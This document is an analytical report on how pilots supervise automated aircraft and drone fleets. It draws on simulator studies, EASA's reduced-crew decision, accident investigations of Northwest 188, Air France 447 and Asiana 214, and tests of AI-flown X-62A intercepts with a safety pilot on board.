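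There are no good figures here for the response time of a pilot who is awake in cruise but has stopped paying attention. Researchers often time how quickly drivers take over automated cars, but a designer shouldn't use those times to set how long a pilot is given to respond. A driver can usually see the hazard through the windscreen, and the car can often slow down or stop. A pilot may have to work out from the instruments which system has failed while keeping the aircraft flying. The time a driver takes to grip the steering wheel is also a poor guide to how long a pilot needs to diagnose a fuel leak. Car studies can still suggest what slows people down, such as reading.

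### The pilot who stays awake

The pilot who stays awake may be less fit to fly than the one who has just woken up. In the A320 study, four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The two who flew alone for the full two and a half hours reported high boredom. One captain said that the tired pilot at the controls could be the bigger problem in an emergency.

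The problem could have come from flying alone, from too little sleep, or from the experiment's ban on caffeine and food, which the pilots would normally use to stay alert. There was also no comparison flight with both pilots on duty. As in Gouraud's experiment, workload ratings were low despite the problem. The captains' average workload on the full-length flights was at most 2.5 out of 5 during the rest period and rose to 3.5 after the fire.

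Someone must also decide when to end the rest. The captains in the A320 study were reluctant to wake their colleague, even though they quickly recognised that an airport closure required it. In the A350 study, pilots who called for help early in the medical emergency had a lower workload than those who waited. A rule that relies on a busy pilot to ask for help may therefore start the transition too late. The automation could instead prompt the pilot to wake their colleague at a set point, such as when an airport closes.

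If the pilot flying becomes incapacitated, nobody may be able to ask for help. In a 1971 simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and 90 seconds on average. If a member of the cabin crew checked the cockpit every 15 minutes instead, detection would take seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long, even if every check revealed the problem. A check might miss confused behaviour, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

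Automatic monitoring has its own gaps:

- **Eye tracking** can detect drowsiness from slow blinks or closed eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere with it.
- **Checks for illogical inputs** work only when the pilot makes inputs, and a pilot in cruise may make none for a long time.
- **Regular prompts** that the pilot must answer, like those used on trains, could catch a pilot who can't respond but might interrupt other work.

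Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A co-pilot can notice sweating, a change of skin colour or an odd remark, and ask a question. Gouraud's experiment also suggested that a pilot can answer prompts without paying attention.

Even a healthy pilot may have to leave the controls to use the toilet during the proposed periods of flying alone, which last up to 150 minutes. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks. If the pilot flying can't wait, the other pilot may have to take over while still groggy.

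### EASA's conclusion and the response

EASA bases its doubts about reduced-crew cruise on the assessment that Rutten and colleagues completed in June 2025. They found no technical or procedural substitute for one pilot checking the other's work. Aircraft manufacturers had not given them details of several proposed systems, including those for briefing a returning pilot, so they couldn't judge how well those systems would work. Their conclusion is therefore stronger evidence against reduced-crew cruise in current cockpits than in future cockpits that include such systems.

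EASA then put the idea on hold. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency will reconsider reduced-crew cruise only after manufacturers develop "smart cockpit" systems and test them rigorously. These systems would have to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide a backup that can keep the aircraft safe by itself. Thierry Dubois's Aviation Week article *Daily Memo* calls the report a change of heart at EASA.

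Pilot groups welcomed the result. A statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* calls it a "clear validation" of pilots' concerns but "not a final verdict". The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, thinks the plans have stalled only temporarily, according to the aviation magazine FLYER. Pilots have jobs at stake as well as safety, but their main medical objections don't depend on that interest. Simons and Maher (2025), writing about the medical risks, also consider incapacitation sensors unavailable or too unreliable. They add that data from long flights with extra pilots can't predict how boredom or sleep would affect a pilot flying alone, because those flights still have two pilots in the cockpit.

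Airbus is still expected to continue its research and development, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*. But the commercial case is less clear than has been argued. The ECA said in an earlier position paper that the plan was meant to extend pilots' maximum flying hours by giving them longer rests, but Rutten and colleagues found no sign that those limits would change. Without a change, they expected no economic benefit for now.

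### When the pilot and automation look at different things

Air-Guardian, a research system from MIT, is designed to act before a pilot asks for help. It compares where the pilot is looking with the parts of the scene that most affect its own vision system. When the two differ, it shifts control towards the automation. If a pilot stares at a screen while the aircraft drifts off course, the system could take some control before the pilot notices the problem.

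But a difference doesn't show that the pilot is wrong, because the pilot may have seen another aircraft that the vision system missed. The Apache team leader who noticed that his planned orbit wouldn't work was paying attention to an overhang that the automatic hold modes didn't account for. Evidence from Jarvis's crews also suggests that two supervisors are more useful when they look at different things. Automation that treats every difference as an error would discourage them from doing so.

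How often an intervention is justified depends on how often pilots look in the wrong place. Suppose they do so 5% of the time, and the system detects a difference in 90% of those cases. Suppose it also detects a difference in 20% of cases where the pilot is looking in the right place. The probability that the pilot is wrong when the system intervenes is then

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.19

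With these invented figures, about four out of five interventions would take control from a pilot who was right. A fair test would therefore need to include cases in which the automation fails to detect something important, and count how often it overrules a pilot who has seen it. It might be safer to use the same comparison to ask the pilot a question or point out what the automation has detected, and to change control only if there is also evidence of danger.

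### From watching a fleet to flying one drone

A person supervising a fleet may have to give one aircraft full attention. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality display built for this. Through a headset, the operator sees a miniature 3D city with the drones flying around its buildings. Selecting a drone zooms in on it. The operator can then fly it by hand or give it a new route, while automation keeps flying the rest.

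In an early version, the display automatically turned, zoomed and followed the selected drone. This let pilots take control faster, but they said it disrupted their awareness of the wider mission. Switching to one aircraft faster can therefore make the others harder to supervise. The final version zooms more gently and marks the selected drone.

Six experienced drone pilots used the system to inspect simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in missions limited to seven minutes. The simulation paused three times in each mission and hid the display while pilots answered questions about what the drones were doing and what would happen next.

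| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Awareness of drone status fell sharply when the number of drones rose from 5 to 10, but each drone covered almost as many points, so a manager who looked only at output would have missed the change. The drop in output per drone at 15 drones is harder to interpret because the drones together covered about 480 of the 532 points, and some may have been running out of work.

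With five drones, the pilots intervened more often and had time to improve the routes. With 15, they relied more on automation and mainly responded to problems. One pilot said that five would be comfortable, ten would be "pushing it", and 15 was something to try only in a simulator. On the working scale, the pilots moved from periodic checking towards being on call because they had too much to watch. The drones did not need less watching, and GPS failures became more frequent as the fleet grew.

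Xu and colleagues suggest that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining awareness, but awareness fell between 5 and 10 drones, so 10 looks optimistic. The limit is uncertain because the study had only six pilots. The study also didn't compare the 3D display with an ordinary screen or report how long pilots took to regain an overview after flying one drone, so it can't show whether the 3D display makes that transition faster.

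### Failures that participants expect

People in an experiment usually expect something to happen. The A350 crews knew that events would interrupt every rest period. Hainley's participants knew they would take over from the autopilot on each approach, and the drone pilots saw GPS failures during their missions. Expecting a problem probably helps people notice it sooner and may lead them to plan their response.

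Fischer and colleagues tried to avoid this by not telling the A320 crews that the rest might end early or that the study was about sleep inertia. But the crews still knew they were in a simulator at a research centre, and the airport closure gave them three minutes of warning that the flight was no longer routine. A real fire might sharpen a pilot's attention or overwhelm it, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

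A pilot supervising an automated aircraft may go years without a failure. The fault in the earlier example occurs once in 10,000 hours of cruise, so a pilot who spends 500 hours a year in cruise would meet it about once every 20 years. No experiment can reproduce that wait, and when the fault happens several times in an afternoon, participants learn to look for it.

Researchers can surprise pilots more realistically by hiding a single failure in an otherwise routine session and using only each pilot's first response. They could then repeat the failure to see how much faster pilots respond when they expect it. This would require many pilots, because each can be properly surprised only once. Fischer and colleagues recruited only five crews in ten months.

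## Evidence from aircraft in service and flight test

Accident and incident reports show how crews behave when they have no reason to expect a failure. The crew of Northwest 188 stopped monitoring their flight, the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected without advance warning, and the pilots of Asiana 214 relied on an autothrottle that had stopped controlling their speed.

### Northwest 188: 77 minutes out of contact

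On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 with 144 passengers flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, a Denver controller had told the crew at 18:57 to change radio frequency. The first officer read the new frequency back but probably never pressed the button to activate it. The captain was probably on a toilet break and so not there to notice the mistake.

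After the captain returned, the pilots began discussing a new scheduling system and opened their laptops, which the airline banned on the flight deck. The captain later estimated that the conversation lasted about 15 minutes, but the aircraft was out of contact for 77 minutes.

During that time, the airline sent eight text messages, which appeared on a screen without a sound. The cockpit displays also showed at least nine messages about the aircraft's position as it neared Minneapolis, and the autopilot switched from navigation mode to heading mode. The pilots noticed none of this until a flight attendant phoned to ask about their arrival. They then called a controller, turned back and landed safely.

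On the working scale, a quiet cruise requires the pilot to check the path periodically and be on call for the radio. This crew neither checked the path nor remained on call. The lapse with the radio is more instructive, because a pilot is on call only if radio calls can reach them. The pilots heard other radio traffic over the speakers, which may have made the radio seem to be working.

Nearly 30 minutes passed before a controller identified the flight as out of contact, though FAA instructions tell controllers to treat an aircraft as possibly suspicious after five minutes. Two controllers had gone off shift without telling their replacements that the flight hadn't checked in. Controllers told the NTSB that they lost contact with flights several times a shift and usually regained it quickly, which the NTSB thinks made them complacent. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure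 to monitor the radio, the instruments and the progress of the flight.

### Air France 447: the autopilot disconnects

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night, through an area of storms. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The table follows the timeline in the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation authority.

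| Time after disconnection | Aircraft | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts to roll right | Takes the controls | Acknowledges |
| First 11 s | Nose rises; stall warning sounds briefly | Makes large corrections to the roll and pulls the nose up | Notices the loss of airspeed readings |
| 13–20 s | Climbs | Continues to correct the roll | Reads out system messages |
| About 20–45 s | Still climbs | Lowers the nose, but not enough | Tells his colleague to descend, returns to the fault, then calls the captain |
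| 46 s | Continuous stall warning begins | Applies full thrust and raises the nose | Keeps calling the captain |
| 92 s | Falls | Takes control back almost immediately | Briefly takes control |
| 97 s | Falls at about 10,000 feet per minute | Holds the nose up | Captain returns |
| 263 s | Hits the sea | | |

All 228 people on board died.

Unlike the Northwest pilots, these two had been thinking about the flight. The pilot flying was worried about turbulence and kept returning to the idea of climbing above the cloud. The BEA describes this as typical of cruise, when crews trust the automation, concentrate on weather, route and fuel, and watch for faults passively until something goes wrong.

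The required attention then rose immediately to the level needed to fly by hand. An alarm signaled the disconnection, and the pilot flying took over within seconds. Neither pilot had an explanation, and none of the messages on the system display identified unreliable airspeed as the problem. The monitoring pilot looked for the fault and at first didn't notice that the aircraft was climbing. He then attended to the flight path for about 12 seconds before returning to the fault.

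The alerts made this harder. An altitude chime sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The stall warning later stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the correct action, this set off the warning again.

The BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it, noticed the change in flight path late, and never recognised the stall. It attributed the abrupt first movements partly to surprise and to a lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude.

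Looking at the instruments more often would have gained the crew very little time, because the alarm sounded as soon as the autopilot disconnected. Re-engagement took almost all the available time. The invented turboprop example allowed 300 seconds to deal with an urgent fault in cruise, but this crew had roughly a minute before recovery became doubtful. The captain came back too late, even though he returned within a minute of the first call, much sooner than the resting pilots in the EASA study could have returned to duty.

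### Asiana 214: nobody was controlling the speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in good visibility but was too high. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot flying tried to descend faster by selecting a different autopilot mode. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it doesn't control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

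AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that the monitoring pilot probably missed the change of autopilot mode because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough to extend the flaps further. He therefore wanted the airspeed to fall at that point.

At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the correct approach speed of 137 knots, but the engines were at idle and it was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon an approach like this. They became aware of the low speed and path at about 200 feet but didn't start to go around until they were below 100, too low for the aircraft to recover. According to the NTSB, the monitoring pilot called "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

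The correct airspeed reading at 500 feet was misleading because it did not show where the speed was heading. In the earlier sampling example, a pilot who saw the airspeed exactly on target could wait about 20 seconds before looking again. That rule assumes something is holding the speed near its target. With the engines at idle, nothing was holding it, and at 1,200 feet per minute the aircraft would have descended from 500 feet to 100 in 20 seconds. How long a pilot can safely look away therefore depends on the automation's mode, and a pilot who mistakes the mode will also misjudge how often to look.

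The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also listed the complexity of the autopilot and autothrottle as a contributing factor, along with inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. For example, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, but on this approach they never were. The NTSB found that some pilots switched them off and on again as an informal practice, which the 777 manuals didn't mention.

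Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained the proper speed even after the pilot put it in hold mode, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a public broadcaster's report on the findings. Christopher Hart of the NTSB said in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* that good piloting includes looking out for surprises in the automation, and that good design includes minimising them. Asiana has a strong point about attention, because an autothrottle that protected the speed in every mode would need less watching on every approach. But that doesn't excuse the continued descent below 500 feet, when the thrust and descent rate both showed that something was wrong.

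### What investigators can know about attention

Flight recorders store control movements but not where the pilots were looking, and the BEA also had no record of what the crew's weather radar showed. It gives five possible reasons why the pilot flying kept raising the nose, including mental overload and the attraction of clear sky above the cloud, but does not choose among them. Each pilot's column in the table above is therefore partly inferred from what he said and did.

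Interviews fill some gaps but depend on memory, as the Northwest captain's estimate of 15 minutes did. The flight attendant remembered phoning the cockpit at about 20:15. The pilots said her call alerted them, but they were already on the radio at 20:12:46.

Hindsight is harder to correct for. Investigators know which instrument mattered, while the Air France pilots faced several apparent faults at once. The BEA partly guards against this by comparing the pilots with crews in earlier incidents. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and in the cases it studied, crews who lost airspeed readings tended not to fly the emergency manoeuvre at all. These omissions were therefore common and can't by themselves explain why this flight crashed.

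### The flights that end normally

Accident files overstate how often supervision fails because investigators rarely open a file when it succeeds. Suppose airline crews select the wrong autopilot mode 10,000 times in a year and catch 9,900 of the errors. Of the 100 they miss, 99 do no harm and one causes a crash. The accident file contains one error, which the crew missed, so the failure rate looks like 100%. The real rate is 1%. (These numbers are invented.)

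The same selection also hides lapses. If the Northwest first officer had pressed the button, the pilots could have had the same conversation over their laptops, answered the next radio call, and landed without anyone finding out. Accident files therefore exaggerate the share of errors that end badly and leave out most of the inattention.

Airlines can get a fairer count from line observation, in which a trained observer rides in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records the crew's errors and whether anyone catches them. For a supervising pilot, the most useful figures would be how many wrong modes and path deviations occur per flight, how many the crew catches, and how long that takes. Pilots probably behave better when observed, and the observer can't see what they are thinking. Even so, a failure rate can't be calculated from the three cases without counts of this kind.

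The investigations give limited evidence about ordinary flights. Controllers who lost contact with an aircraft usually regained it quickly, and the BEA notes that thousands of flights a year cross the same storm belt without incident. Together with Pritchett's figure for malfunctions that crews handle without serious consequences, this shows that serious outcomes are rare. But none of these figures isolates errors in supervising automation, so they don't measure how well pilots monitor it.

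### Monitoring guidance and what crews manage

Crews monitor less than FAA policy ("at all times") or UK guidance (as if flying by hand) calls for. The BEA describes crews in normal cruise as confidently trusting the automation, and Jarvis's crews mostly did not watch the attitude display. These were ordinary crews on uneventful flights, and a more firmly worded rule seems unlikely to change how they monitor by much.

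The FAA's 2022 advice to arrange other work around the most vulnerable phases is more realistic. It fits the Asiana approach well but Air France 447 less well, because cruise is normally quiet and the danger came from the weather. The BEA considers crossing the storm belt one of the times that need the whole crew's attention, and calculates that if the captain had stayed until the crossing was over, his rest would have been delayed by only about 15 minutes. A schedule for pilots' attention therefore has to depend on conditions as well as the phase of flight.

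Such guidance still lacks some basic facts it needs. In *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation*, Jeremy Wang adapts a list of questions from a 1980 NASA report for today's builders and operators. They include which failures a pilot detects better as a passive monitor than as an active controller, and how long the pilot takes to "warm up" when switching from one role to the other. Wang, an executive at the Canadian autonomous aircraft developer Ribbit, offers these as questions to work through and gives no data to answer them.

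### One pilot supervising dozens of delivery drones

Pilots at the delivery company Wing each supervise many drones at once. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six of these pilots on the company's own interface and simulator at a Wing training centre. Each pilot completed two one-hour trials. The first had about 30 drones in the air, flying from either 10 or 24 bases, and the second had an average of 76, from 24 bases.

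The drones made their deliveries without help. The pilot watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and decided whether to pause the operation, which would stop further drones from taking off. Each trial included an encounter with one crewed aircraft, an encounter with two, and a change in the weather.

| Average result | About 30 drones, 10 bases | About 30 drones, 24 bases | About 76 drones, 24 bases |
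|---|---|---|---|
| Workload from body sensors (0–100; overload from 60) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload from pilots' ratings (14–100) | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Before analysing these results, the researchers had built a workload model in which monitoring *n* drones takes

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

where *a* is the workload of monitoring one. Under this formula, going from 30 drones to 76 raises the monitoring workload by about 17%. With the other tasks added, the model predicted averages of 78 and 92, well into overload. The measured workload was less than half of either figure and hardly changed. The sensor estimates could be too low, since they come from the university's own algorithm, but the pilots' ratings were also close to the bottom of the scale.

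The number of drones may have mattered so little because pilots were mainly supervising the airspace, which was the same size however many drones were in it. In the gaze data, 71% of the time pilots spent looking at the four displays went to the map of crewed aircraft and only 24% to the display of their own drones.

Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these "debunk" the theory that adding drones harms a pilot's performance. Every pilot did the 76-drone trial second, so practice could have hidden any extra difficulty, and with only six pilots the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result also applies only to drones that need almost nothing from the pilot. In Xu and colleagues' study, inspection pilots often had to intervene, and their awareness fell as the number of drones rose from 5 to 10.

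The awareness scores are also less reassuring than they look, because for most of each trial the right answer to two of the three questions was "no", meaning the pilot didn't expect to change anything. The weather change was a harder test because it required the pilot to pause the operation. In the first trial, four of the six pilots had not paused it when the researchers questioned them about two minutes after the change, and three still hadn't after almost six minutes. The pilots knew roughly when an update was due, but it appeared as new text on a small display with no alert. Most of them did better in the second trial, which Adams and colleagues attribute to learning.

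So a pilot can be well able to handle a job and still miss an important change, as happened in the Northwest cockpit. Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to look for factors that do make the job harder, such as the area's size and geographical variety and how densely the drones fly.

### The safety pilot in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test software that flies the aircraft. In April 2026, AI agents flew it through 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The Air Force made the tests public in August.

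The target was a real T-38 jet, and the AI tracked its heat with an infrared sensor. In earlier tests of this kind, the target or the sensor data was often simulated. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* points out that real sensor data is noisy and incomplete, so the software could lose track of the target or misjudge its position in ways a simulation might not reveal. Relying on real sensor data also makes the supervising pilot's job harder, because an odd manoeuvre could be a sensible response to something the pilot can't see.

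A safety pilot was on board for every flight to comply with Air Force rules and to take manual control if necessary. New Atlas doesn't specify what that pilot had to watch, what would have triggered a takeover, or whether one occurred. The pilot probably had to watch continuously, given the closing speeds of two jets manoeuvring near each other, but this is an inference and not a reported procedure.

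Lockheed Martin, which developed the AI, calls its performance reliable. Even if the pilot never had to intervene, 27 intercepts would be too few to establish that the AI doesn't need a safety pilot. A system that required intervention on one intercept in ten would still have about a 6% chance of completing 27 without it. Test pilots prepare for each manoeuvre, expect the software to make mistakes and fly short missions, so their vigilance is a poor guide to how vigilant an ordinary squadron pilot would be on a long patrol.

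### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force plans to have at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to direct them from the air. At a conference in December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that the mental load on operators was already overwhelming and that connecting all the drones' sensors could give people more data than they can handle. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports his remarks and adds that the number of drones per pilot is still unclear. Past proposals range from three to eight.

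Eight is far fewer than the 76 drones a Wing pilot supervised without strain, but a Wing pilot sits at a desk and has one main decision to make. A fighter pilot has to direct each drone, judge what its sensors have found and decide what to attack while flying in combat. The attention required therefore probably depends more on how many decisions the pilot has to make than on how many drones there are.

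Cropsey gave no measurements, so his warning shows what worries the Air Force, not how much a pilot can handle. He proposes reducing what reaches the pilot to a few simple, intuitive choices. This would lower the workload, but the pilot would then depend on the software not to leave out anything important, much as the Air France crew depended on system messages that never identified the airspeed readings as unreliable. He wants the Air Force to do its trial and error in simulation before putting pilots at risk. Those simulations could also be used to record where pilots look and what they miss.
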